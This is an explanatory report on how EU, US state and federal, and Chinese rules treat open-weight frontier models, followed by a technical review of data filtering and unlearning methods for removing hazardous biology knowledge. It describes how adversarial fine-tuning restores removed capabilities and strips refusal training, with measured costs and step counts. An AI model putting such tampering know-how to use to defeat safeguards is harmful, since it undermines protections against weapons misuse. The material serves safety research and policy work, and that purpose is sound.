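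The developer may redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. It must describe what kind of information it redacted and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. In a report on tampering, it could publish the cost and result of an attack but withhold the method testers used to restore a capability, since publishing that would help others do the same.

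California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident". New York and Illinois give them 72 hours once they have good reason to believe that one has occurred. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the official code in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). From then on, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. The statement identifies the company, its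 owners and its contacts but does not cover the model's safeguards, so filing it is a formality and does not amount to approval for release.

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the independent audit the law's significant step beyond the other two laws. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the state disclosure requirement and whistleblower rules apply from January 2027, and the framework and audit duties apply from January 2028.

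The engrossed bill, which predates the signed Act, describes the audit in detail. Every year, a large developer would have to hire an auditor, and neither could have a financial interest in the other. The auditor could see unredacted documents, though the developer could require it to read them on the premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It would also have to keep the full report for as long as the model is deployed and for five years afterwards. That period has no obvious end if the model's weights remain available to download.

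California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's law and the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* both set maximums of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These are small sums for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, and the EU's maximum is much higher, at 3% of worldwide turnover.

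### Do the state laws apply to safeguards that others can remove?

None of the three laws specifies how much fine-tuning a safeguard must withstand. A developer could publish a frontier model protected only by refusal training without violating any express technical requirement, although some of the laws' general duties are still relevant to that choice.

The framework must cover how the developer assesses whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". Refusal training leaves such capabilities in place, so measuring only how often a model refuses does not show whether it has them. The framework must also cover how the developer reviews whether its mitigations are adequate when deciding to deploy. Because the definition of deployment includes making a model available for modification, an official could argue that mitigations for an open-weight release must be adequate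 against modification. The argument is sound but untested, and the laws let the developer choose its own thresholds.

A large developer has to comply with its own framework, so the more specific its promises are, the clearer it is whether it has broken the rule. Suppose the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model promises to fine-tune every model on hazardous biology before publishing its weights, and to withhold any model that then scores above 60 on a chosen test. If it skips the test, or publishes a model that scores 70, it can face a penalty. A competitor that promised only to "consider misuse risks" could publish the same model without breaching its framework. Developers therefore have a reason to keep their frameworks vague, at least until officials start rejecting vague ones.

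All three laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. This may be their most useful provision for judging claims of capability removal. If a company announces that it has removed knowledge of biological weapons from its model, but its own testers restored that knowledge with a day of fine-tuning, the announcement is probably misleading. A statement made in good faith is not a violation if it was reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that tested the removal properly and reported its limits should therefore not be in violation, even if somebody later finds a better attack.

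SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing serious safety risks if they report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger to the public, to the attorney general. This protection could apply to an evaluator who reports that managers ignored a failed tampering test.

The definition of catastrophic risk limits all of these duties. It covers a single incident in which a model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. It includes expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", which seems to exclude attacks in which a skilled criminal directs an open-weight model through each step. The state laws therefore give developers less reason to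 remove hacking ability than knowledge of pathogens.

Another exclusion covers information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore disregard what anyone could find in a textbook, but it cannot disregard a danger merely because a rival's open-weight model already provides the same information. Developers often justify releasing a model by arguing that it is no more dangerous than its predecessors. Under this exclusion, that argument fails unless the information is also available outside foundation models.

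The incident rules require little reporting of tampering after release. Unauthorised modification of the weights is an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Even then, the clause may not apply, because open-weight licences normally authorise modification. Harm from a materialised catastrophic risk is also an incident, whoever modified the model. Thousands of people could therefore remove a model's safeguards without anyone having to file a report, and the duty to report might first arise only after a catastrophe.

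The required cybersecurity practices cover only "unreleased" weights. Like the EU Code's security duty, they apply to the unpublished original model but not to the unlearned version that the developer publishes.

New York's regulator has the most direct means of asking developers for more information. Its office within the Department of Financial Services may adopt rules and consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. For instance, it could ask large developers to report how their safeguards performed under fine-tuning, without waiting for a new statute. Illinois's auditors have the narrower task of checking whether a developer has complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. The engrossed bill does not require them to attack the model themselves.

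### Federal policy without a federal statute

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI and national security on 2 June 2026. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in early July the White House was in advanced talks with developers about voluntary safety and security standards for new models, and that it had shared a draft with them by late July but had published nothing by the end of the month. An open-weight developer therefore could not look up what the standards would contain, and would not have been obliged to follow them.

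The order also led to Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse headed by the Treasury Department that helps agencies, infrastructure operators and AI companies fix software flaws that AI models discover. The aim is to fix these flaws before attackers can exploit them, even if those attackers get capable models. This may complement capability removal in cybersecurity, where removal is especially hard, but it does not make any particular model safer to publish.

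In July, more than 20 companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed an open letter urging the administration not to restrict open weights. They argued that restrictions would concentrate power in a few developers and hurt small businesses that rely on cheaper Chinese models. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a categorical ban but wanted mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Under his proposal, developers could still release the weights of a model that passed, but the result would depend on whether the test included fine-tuning.

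In September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. It is also voluntary, and it creates no legal penalty for a signatory that publishes a poorly protected model, though the company might embarrass itself.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral that day to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. The bill uses much of the states' language and their threshold of 10^26 operations, but it defines a large developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue over three years and at least $1 billion in AI development spending. This definition would cover a heavily funded laboratory that sells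 very little, which the states' revenue test would miss.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, gives "releasing a model weight" as an example of a substantial modification, meaning a significant change in deployment that calls for an assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that had offered a model through an API for six months could not simply reuse its old assessment when it published the weights. It would have to issue a new transparency report, and any honest assessment would have to consider what people can do with the weights that they could not do through the API. An official in the Commerce Department would write the detailed criteria.

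Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a licensed outside verifier. The verifier would judge whether the mitigations are enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. For an open-weight model, the verifier would have to estimate how likely someone is to remove the safeguards. If the safeguard is refusal training, the verifier should treat removal as almost certain. Effective data filtering could lower the risk, and the developer could count research access and cheaper products as benefits. Reasonable verifiers might reach quite different conclusions from the same evidence.

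Developers of public weights could comply with these duties, since they can assess a model, hire a verifier and publish a report before release. Incident reporting would be harder. The bill counts any unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident, whereas the states also require that somebody dies or is injured. A developer whose licence forbids removing the safeguards might therefore have to report every stripped copy it learns about, while one whose licence allows all modifications would have no unauthorised ones to report. Congress could avoid penalising the more careful licence by limiting the clause to weights that the developer has not published.

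The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce order a developer to suspend or restrict development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order expires after 45 days and a final order after 90, unless the Secretary renews it on a fresh finding. Each violation could cost up to $10 million per day.

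The developer of a closed model can obey such an order by shutting off access. A developer of public weights could take down its download page, stop its own hosted service and ask repositories to delete copies. Since deployment means making a model available to others, this would probably satisfy an order to suspend deployment. But as with a recall in the EU, existing copies would still work, so the danger would continue, and the summary has no provision for those copies.

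The order could last indefinitely. The Secretary must lift it when the developer meets its conditions or the risk has passed, but the risk may never pass while copies are in circulation. Repeated renewals would then keep the original developer from distributing a model that everyone else could still obtain. These difficulties strengthen the case for removing a capability before release, when the developer can still correct a failure.

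The bill had not become law by December 2026. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By 1 December, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might advance it without Obernolte, according to Politico (cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The original would override the closely related laws in California, New York and Illinois. Trahan's revision would override only state laws less strict than the federal one, and would require more incident reporting. Bills lapse if they have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce theirs. A developer planning a release in 2027 should prepare for the state laws and treat the federal bill as a sign of what may come later.

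### Reviews before release and kill switches

Other bills would have the government examine models before release. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act, introduced in July 2026, would set up a framework for testing frontier models before deployment. The American AI Security Act would have the National Security Agency review models before release. An open-weight developer can submit to such a review as easily as any other developer, because it still controls the only copies of the weights. But if reviewers only prompted the model and missed a capability that fine-tuning restores, they could not correct the mistake after release by asking for an update, because the developer cannot change copies that others have downloaded.

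The AI Kill Switch Act is much harder to reconcile with open weights. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. According to a description quoted by Lau and colleagues, it would require developers of the most powerful systems to "maintain the technical capability to throttle, suspend, or shut them down".

A developer has no such control over weights on other people's computers. It could distribute the model with software that needs regular authorization from a central server to run, but users could run the same weights with different software. It could also ask cloud companies to stop hosting the model. That would affect many ordinary users and businesses, but a determined group could keep a copy on its own machines.

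Whether an open-weight developer could comply therefore depends on what lawmakers mean by "system". If they mean only the service that the developer operates, the developer can comply by switching it off, but the requirement would not cover the published copies, which nobody can recall. If they mean every running copy of the model, no developer can comply after publishing the weights, and the bill would in effect ban open release of the models it covers.

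An open-weight model that had never learned any hazardous biology would still be impossible to shut down. Lawmakers who worry mainly about weapons could exempt models whose hazardous capabilities stay removed under strong tampering tests. Lawmakers who worry about a model acting outside human control would have less reason to exempt them, because a model can evade control without knowing how to make a pathogen.

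### China's binding rules and its advice

China's most relevant binding rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in 2023. They apply to companies that offer text, images or other AI-generated content to the public in mainland China, including through an API. They do not apply to organisations that develop or use the technology without offering such a service.

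Providers must use lawful training data and prevent their services from producing prohibited content, including material that endangers national security or promotes terrorism. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop producing it, report the matter, and correct the model, for example through further training. Providers of services that can influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities.

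These duties apply to a company that runs a public chatbot, and there is no computing threshold. Publishing weights does not trigger them, so a company that only uploads a model seems to fall outside the measures. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba all run public services, so they have to satisfy the regulator about the version that Chinese users see. Satisfying the regulator does not show how the downloadable version behaves after someone abroad has fine-tuned it.

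The accompanying technical requirements also focus on behaviour. In 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, called for services to refuse at least 95% of a set of test questions they should not answer. This is a demanding test of refusal training, but it provides little evidence of whether harmful capabilities have been removed.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, first published in 2024, comes closer to capability removal. It advises developers to exclude from training data any sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and on missiles. This advice is more explicit about weapons than the EU Code's example of data filtering. The second version, published in 2025, also treats the misuse of open-source models as a risk to manage.

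However, the framework is guidance, and developers face no penalty under it for leaving the hazardous documents in. It also does not specify how much fine-tuning a filtered model should withstand. Officials outside China assessing a Chinese open-weight model should not assume that its developer followed the advice, and should ask for evidence of filtering or test the model directly.

### The rules compared

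Of the jurisdictions compared, only the EU expressly expects safeguards to withstand modification, but the Code sets no numerical standard for this.

| Rule | Main duty | Legal force | Trigger | Open weights | Robustness to modification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Assess and reduce systemic risk | Act binding; Code voluntary | Presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Covered | Code asks for "sufficiently robust" safeguards |
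| California SB 53 | Publish a framework and risk summaries; report incidents | Binding | Above 10^26 operations; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | Covered | No standard, but misleading claims are unlawful |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California, plus a disclosure statement | Binding from January 2027 | As in California | Covered, except academic research at New York universities | No standard; regulator may add reporting duties |
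| Illinois SB 315 | As in New York, plus an annual audit | Binding in stages from January 2027 | As in California | Covered | No standard; auditors check compliance with the developer's framework |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Follow safety and security standards | Voluntary | New frontier models | Standards still an unpublished draft in July 2026 | Standards still an unpublished draft in July 2026 |
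| FRONTIER Act | Publish a framework; undergo audits; obey emergency orders | Bill | Above 10^26 operations, with higher tiers by revenue and spending | Covered; publishing weights can require a new assessment | No fixed standard; verifiers judge the largest developers' mitigations |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down a system | Bill | "Most powerful" AI systems | Compliance impossible if the duty includes downloaded copies | None; the duty concerns control |
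| China's Interim Measures | Prevent prohibited content; assess and register certain services | Binding | Offering a service to the public in mainland China | Hosted services covered; weights alone apparently not | None |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework | Manage risks, including by filtering weapons data | Advice | None | Discusses misuse of open-source models | No fixed standard |

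## Filtering training data so that the capability is never learned

The EU's Code of Practice and China's safety framework both suggest data filtering without explaining how to do it. *Deep Ignorance* gives the fullest public account, and its code and models are available. Later experiments have tested other filters. Researchers have also studied a related approach, in which a model learns hazardous material but stores it only in weights that the developer can delete before release.

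### The procedure, step by step

The developer first has to define the hazardous domain precisely enough for a computer to sort documents by it. O'Brien and colleagues used the definition behind the WMDP benchmark. Li and colleagues had collected 24,453 scientific papers close to the benchmark's biology questions as examples of what to remove, and 66,360 papers on general biology as examples of what to keep. Web text is far more varied than scientific papers, so O'Brien's team also had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, articles and exams.

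Next, the team used a language model to extract technical terms from the hazardous papers, and kept 6,178 that were fairly specific to them. It then searched all the pretraining data for these terms and sent any document containing at least two on to closer inspection. The other 91.6% of documents needed only the text search, which takes almost no compute.

The flagged documents then go to a classifier, a small language model that estimates how likely a document is to be hazardous. The developer picks a threshold and removes every document that scores above it. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their classifier on about 198,000 labelled examples and set the threshold at about 1%, so even a small estimated chance that a document was hazardous was enough to remove it.

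Removing documents leaves less text to train on, which could weaken a model whatever those documents were about. To make up the difference, the team repeated a little of the remaining text and, for one of its filters, added documents that the word list had flagged but the classifier had cleared.

The developer then trains the model from scratch and compares it with an unfiltered twin of the same design and amount of training. Without a twin, a low score on hazardous biology might only mean that the model is weak in general. But a full-size twin doubles the cost. For the 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier EU example, it would take another 6.7 million chip-hours, or about €27 million at €4 per chip-hour. It would also leave the developer with a set of weights that has the harmful capability. The developer would probably compare a smaller filtered and unfiltered pair instead and assume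 that the result carries over to the full-size model.

### Precision, recall and lost documents

Evaluators judge a filter by its recall, the share of hazardous documents it removes, and its precision, the share of removed documents that are hazardous. Suppose a million documents include 10,000 hazardous ones, and a word list flags 24,500, of which 9,800 are hazardous. Recall is 98% and precision is 40%. If the developer deletes every flagged document, it loses 14,700 harmless documents and leaves 200 hazardous ones in the data.

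Suppose a classifier then reviews the flagged documents and removes 10,000 of them, of which 9,000 are hazardous. Precision rises to 90%, and the developer loses 1,000 harmless documents. But recall falls to 90%, so 1,000 hazardous documents remain in the training data, five times as many as before. Because the classifier reviews only flagged documents, it can't catch hazardous ones that the word list missed.

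O'Brien and colleagues accepted low precision in their word list to get high recall. On a set of labelled documents that included web pages, the list had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%. Its precision on the training text was probably much lower. The list flagged 8.42% of pretraining documents, but only 0.94% of pretraining documents were both flagged and rated by the classifier as more likely hazardous than not. If the classifier was roughly right, about eight in nine of the flagged documents were harmless. Discussion of Covid-19 often caused errors. Even with the classifier's review, the filter discarded an article on oil prices during the Omicron wave and a Wikipedia page about a basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short.

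### Cost and results at 6.9 billion parameters

Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 chips. Including the work of building the word list and classifier, the most compute-intensive version took 2.6 × 10^20 FLOP, or 0.83% of the compute used to train the model. The percentage should be lower for a larger model, because the compute for filtering depends on the amount of text, while the compute for training also depends on the number of weights. If the developer of the 100-billion-parameter model screened its 20 trillion tokens using the same compute per token, filtering would take about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly 0.025% of the training run. The main expense in the research was training the models to compare, and the compute contract for all of the project's pretraining runs was $476,000.

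The team's "strong" filter deleted every document that the word list flagged. The "weak" filter did the same for the first 500 billion tokens but also used the classifier for the final 50 billion, which contained a much higher proportion of science.

| | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents removed, first 500 billion tokens | None | 8.42% | 8.42% |
| Documents removed, final 50 billion tokens | None | 9.36% | 4.96% |
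| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Hazardous biology, completion | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Random guessing scores 25% on both tests of hazardous biology. The multiple-choice test uses only the 868 WMDP questions that are hard to guess. In the completion test, evaluators never show the model the four options together, and instead measure the probability it assigns to each answer. Both filtered models scored close to chance on completion but nine or ten points above it on multiple choice. Seeing the options together makes it easier to eliminate wrong answers, so some of those extra points may not reflect knowledge of biology.

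Filtering barely changed general ability. The model trained with the weak filter had a higher average score, mostly because it gained seven points on one reading test, so the higher average is little evidence that filtering improves a model.

Even the unfiltered model had relatively little biology knowledge, because the team stopped training once it answered half of the full set of biology questions correctly. It scored 43% on the 868 harder questions, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a Meta model of similar size, scored 65%. A filter for a commercial model would have to keep out much more knowledge.

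The team then tried to put the knowledge back. The filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning on about 305 million tokens, where a step is one update of the weights. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining had usually failed within a few hundred steps, and filtering lasted more than ten times as long as the ones tested in this experiment. Tampering with the models' internal activity raised scores on the multiple-choice test but not on the completion test.

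O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very many, since anyone who can run a hundred could run several thousand more at little extra cost. They think the main obstacle for an attacker would be collecting good training text, which could take tens of thousands of dollars and expert help. That might stop an amateur, but it would hardly stop a group with the €1 million budget mentioned in the Code's security provisions.

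### Other filters and other sizes

Anthropic obtained a weaker result in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), which compared pairs of models trained with and without documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered the score on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, which removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. By the same measure, the weak filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed half of the advantage on multiple-choice questions and over four-fifths on completion questions. Anthropic's filtered model showed no significant loss in general knowledge, prose, code or natural science. The paper describes the model only as medium-sized and does not test whether fine-tuning restores the knowledge, which is what an open-weight developer most needs to know.

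Chen and colleagues built six classifiers to filter training data and tested them on documents that a language model had written for the purpose. The most accurate one needed too much compute to run on the whole training set, so they used it only to recheck documents that a less compute-intensive classifier had flagged. Models trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data, although the filter was meant to make them do worse. Filtering with the less compute-intensive classifier alone worked better. Chen and colleagues suspect that this is because real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones. A developer who reports only a filter's accuracy on labelled examples has therefore not shown that it works.

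Developers can also filter individual tokens instead of whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) did this with medical text, so that a news story containing two sentences about medicine could stay in the data without them. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge because they could not afford models large enough to show dangerous capabilities. In one version, the model could read the medical tokens but was not trained to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaced them.

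The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, and filtering became more effective as they grew. With the blank markers, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. Deleting whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the compute. The token-filtered model lost a little knowledge of general biology, the subject closest to medicine.

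Filtering's advantage over unlearning was less clear. Rathi and Radford counted how many tokens of fine-tuning each 1.8-billion-parameter model would need to match the unfiltered model on medical text. Models trained with token removal needed 13 times as many as models treated with the unlearning method that Li and colleagues had proposed with WMDP. Models trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many, far short of the factor of ten in *Deep Ignorance*. Differences between the experiments could explain the gap. Rathi and Radford measured text prediction, while *Deep Ignorance* measured test answers. Medicine is also a much broader subject than hazardous virology, and the two studies compared filtering with different safeguards. Still, developers can't assume that document filtering always makes a model ten times harder to tamper with. Larger models also needed less fine-tuning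 relative to their original training, whichever safeguard they had.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found a similar trend with size in models that process protein sequences instead of text. Leaving out viral proteins made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins without harming their modelling of other proteins. The larger models, which had up to 3 billion weights, tended to lose more of their ability on the viral tasks. Both trends are encouraging, but they come from models smaller than those in *Deep Ignorance*, and many open-weight releases are far larger still. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that the filter misses.

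Developers may be able to strengthen filtering with active suppression. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on filtered text and periodically reversed the usual weight updates to make the models worse at predicting medical text. At 1 billion weights, an attacker needed more than 20 times as many tokens to bring the model up to an unfiltered model's level as after filtering alone. This result also concerns medicine and a small model. A cruder form of suppression failed at a larger scale. When O'Brien and colleagues added documents full of false biology to the training text, their filtered models often scored higher on hazardous biology than without those documents.

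### Confining knowledge to removable weights

A filter has to identify hazardous text correctly, because whatever it misses can influence any weight in the model. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that trains the model on the hazardous text too, but uses text labelled hazardous to update only a set of weights reserved in advance. The developer deletes these weights after training, which should remove the capability.

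The method in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) also sets the reserved weights to zero while the model processes harmless text during training, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. Deleting those weights at the end should therefore do little damage.

This approach may tolerate poor labelling better than filtering. Cloud and colleagues labelled only a limited part of the data and found that capabilities still ended up in the reserved region. A plausible reason is that once a model handles a subject in one region, it tends to use that region for unlabelled text on that subject. The developer also gets two models from one training run, a complete one for vetted users and a reduced one to publish.

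*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts the idea to mixture-of-experts models, which divide many of their weights into blocks called experts and use only a few experts for each token. The method can start with a model that already has the hazardous knowledge. Further training on hazardous text changes only a designated group of experts, while the ordinary experts train on general text without access to that group. The hazardous knowledge in the ordinary experts should fade, and the developer can then delete the designated group. The weights shared by all tokens stay frozen during this stage, so any hazardous knowledge in them would presumably remain.

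These models were all trained on the hazardous text, unlike a model whose training data was well filtered. Traces of that text in the published weights could help an attacker rebuild the capability, so a developer should compare such a model's tamper resistance with that of matching models trained on filtered and unfiltered data.

### Where filtering falls short

O'Brien and colleagues tested how well filtered models can use hazardous text that a user supplies. With the help of a language model, they wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of hazardous papers, and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models lacked the relevant knowledge but did well when they had the abstract. A user who connects such a model to a search engine can therefore supply some of what the developer filtered out.

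The team points out that this user could have read the same sources without the model, which limits the extra danger. That argument is fair for looking up single facts, but less convincing for a capable model that could combine dozens of papers and explain them to a novice. The experiment did not test that case, since its questions were meant to be trivial for anyone holding the abstract. Adding circuit breaking after pretraining made the filtered models worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text used together.

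Filtering also does little to prevent behaviour that requires no special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested 1.7-billion-parameter models that other researchers had trained after filtering out toxic and harmful text. These models were only slightly more resistant than unfiltered ones to fine-tuning that made them comply with harmful requests, and they were more vulnerable to some prompts. This fits the team's conjecture that filtering works on precise facts, since a general willingness to comply doesn't depend on such facts.

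Developers usually also want the model to refuse dangerous questions, and the choice of filter can affect how well it does so. Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline medical questions and answer others. The model trained with token removal declined medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, but the one trained with document filtering declined ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

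According to Casper and colleagues, filtering has produced durable safeguards when it covered an entire scientific field, but not for some narrower scientific topics. They also cite one ineffective attempt at filtering, for OpenAI's gpt-oss. A multilingual model would also need a filter that works in every language it learns. The classifier in *Deep Ignorance* learned only from English text, and translation exercises may have caused some of its errors.

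Offensive cybersecurity is probably the hardest capability to filter out, because it overlaps so much with defence. A filter could remove ready-made attack code, but a model also learns to find flaws by reading ordinary software, bug reports and advice on fixing them. A developer that removed all of this would end up with a model that is poor at programming. The successful filtering experiments covered biology, medicine and other weapons-related science, so developers should not use their results to support claims about hacking.

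Casper and colleagues warn that developers may discover a faulty filter only at the end of a long training run and have to start again. For the 100-billion-parameter model, that would mean repeating the €27 million run. Small trial runs reduce this risk and produce evidence for officials, who should ask how much text the filter removed, what threshold it used and how the filtered models compared with their unfiltered twins. Companies have rarely volunteered such details. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all mentioned filtering harmful content from their pretraining data, but that none had explained precisely what they removed or how they checked the result.

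Only developers that pretrain their own models can use this method in full. A company that builds on another developer's weights inherits whatever knowledge they contain, and filtering its own fine-tuning data does not remove it. The company could start from a filtered model, if a suitable one exists, and screen its own data to avoid putting the knowledge back. Otherwise it has to work on a model that has already learned the hazardous material.

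## Removing a capability after training

Casper and colleagues note that once a model has learned something, the knowledge is hard to remove or even substantially change. A short fine-tuning run can stop a model from giving the right answers, but it is much harder to change the weights so that another short run doesn't bring those answers back.

### Forget loss and retain loss

Unlearning is a kind of fine-tuning, so it needs a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from what the developer wants. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to make this number smaller. Most unlearning methods combine two losses:

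total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss.

The developer calculates the forget loss on a forget set of hazardous text and the retain loss on a retain set of harmless text. The forget loss falls as the model loses its knowledge of the hazardous text, and the retain loss rises as the model drifts from its original behaviour. The developer needs both losses because randomising the weights would remove all the hazardous knowledge, and leaving the model untouched would preserve all its original behaviour.

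The weight λ (lambda) sets how much ordinary ability the developer will give up. Suppose a change to the model would lower the forget loss by 10 and raise the retain loss by 1. If λ is 5, the total falls by 5, so the algorithm favours the change. If λ is 20, the total rises by 10, and the algorithm avoids it.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of defining the forget loss. The most direct reverses ordinary training by increasing the model's prediction error on hazardous text. This error has no upper limit, so training can become unstable. A gentler version trains the model to give every possible next token the same probability, which provides a definite end point. A third group of methods disturbs the model's internal activations, which in turn degrades its output.

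Which tokens an unlearning method penalises affects what else the model loses. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) traces the collapse of general ability under some methods to their penalising every token in the forget set. Most of the words in a virology paper, for example, are ordinary ones that the model also needs for other subjects.

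The forget set is also only a sample of the text that a capability draws on. Li and colleagues used the papers behind the WMDP questions. A developer without experts to curate a forget set could have a language model write the hazardous text in the style of a textbook. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) tests this approach on biology and cybersecurity.

### Representation misdirection

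The best-known method for hazardous knowledge is representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, which Li and colleagues published with WMDP in 2024. A language model processes text in layers. Each layer turns the tokens into lists of numbers called activations and hands them to the next. RMU fine-tunes the model until hazardous text produces activations in a random direction at one chosen layer. The later layers then have little to work with, and the model guesses or writes gibberish. Its two losses are:

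forget loss = average of ‖M_new(x) − c·u‖² over hazardous texts x

retain loss = average of ‖M_new(x) − M_old(x)‖² over harmless texts x.

M_new(x) stands for the activations of the model during unlearning, and M_old(x) for those of an untouched copy. The random direction u has length one and stays fixed throughout, and c sets how far along u the activations should go. The squared double bars denote squared distance.

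Real layers produce thousands of numbers per token, but this example uses two. Let u be (0.6, 0.8) and c be 10, so the target is (6, 8). If a hazardous sentence produces activations of (2, 5), the forget loss is (2 − 6)² + (5 − 8)² = 25. If a harmless sentence used to produce (1, 7) and now produces (2, 7), the retain loss is 1. With λ at 10, the total loss is 25 + 10 × 1 = 35, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to move the first pair towards (6, 8) and the second back towards (1, 7).

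Li and colleagues updated only the chosen layer and the two before it, which saved enough memory to apply the method to a 34-billion-parameter model. They used general encyclopedia text as the retain set. They had also collected harmless biology papers, but found that a retain set too similar to the forget set tended to restore the hazardous knowledge. The retain loss therefore did not protect neighbouring subjects, which probably explains why performance fell in introductory virology and computer security. They did not try to remove hazardous chemistry knowledge because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the loss of general ability.

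The biology scores usually quoted for the 7-billion and 34-billion-parameter models come from CUT, the first version of the method. CUT derived its direction from the difference between the model's activations when prompted as a novice and when prompted as an expert. RMU replaced this with a random direction. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) later applied RMU itself to Meta's Llama 3 8B in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Their general-knowledge score excludes biology-related subjects.

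| Model | Method | Hazardous biology, before | Hazardous biology, after | General knowledge, before | General knowledge, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | CUT | 65.5% | 29.3% | 58.5% | 57.0% |
| Yi 34B | CUT | 76.3% | 30.9% | 72.9% | 69.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | RMU | 70.5% | 31.2% | 67.3% | 65.8% |

Scores on hazardous biology questions fall nearly to chance, and scores on general knowledge fall by one to four points. That is a good result for a company that serves its model through an API. Li and colleagues also ran an automated prompt attack, which succeeded against the original 34-billion-parameter model in under 50 steps but still produced only gibberish from the unlearned model after 2,500 steps and seven hours. They tested only two prompts, one on biology and one on cybersecurity.

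The results are much worse under fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues attacked the RMU version of Llama 3 8B in 26 ways, and its biology score rose to 64.9% on average, reversing about 86% of the reduction. Several of the researchers, including Tamirisa, had worked on RMU, so the test is not independent, though they had little reason to make their own earlier method look bad.

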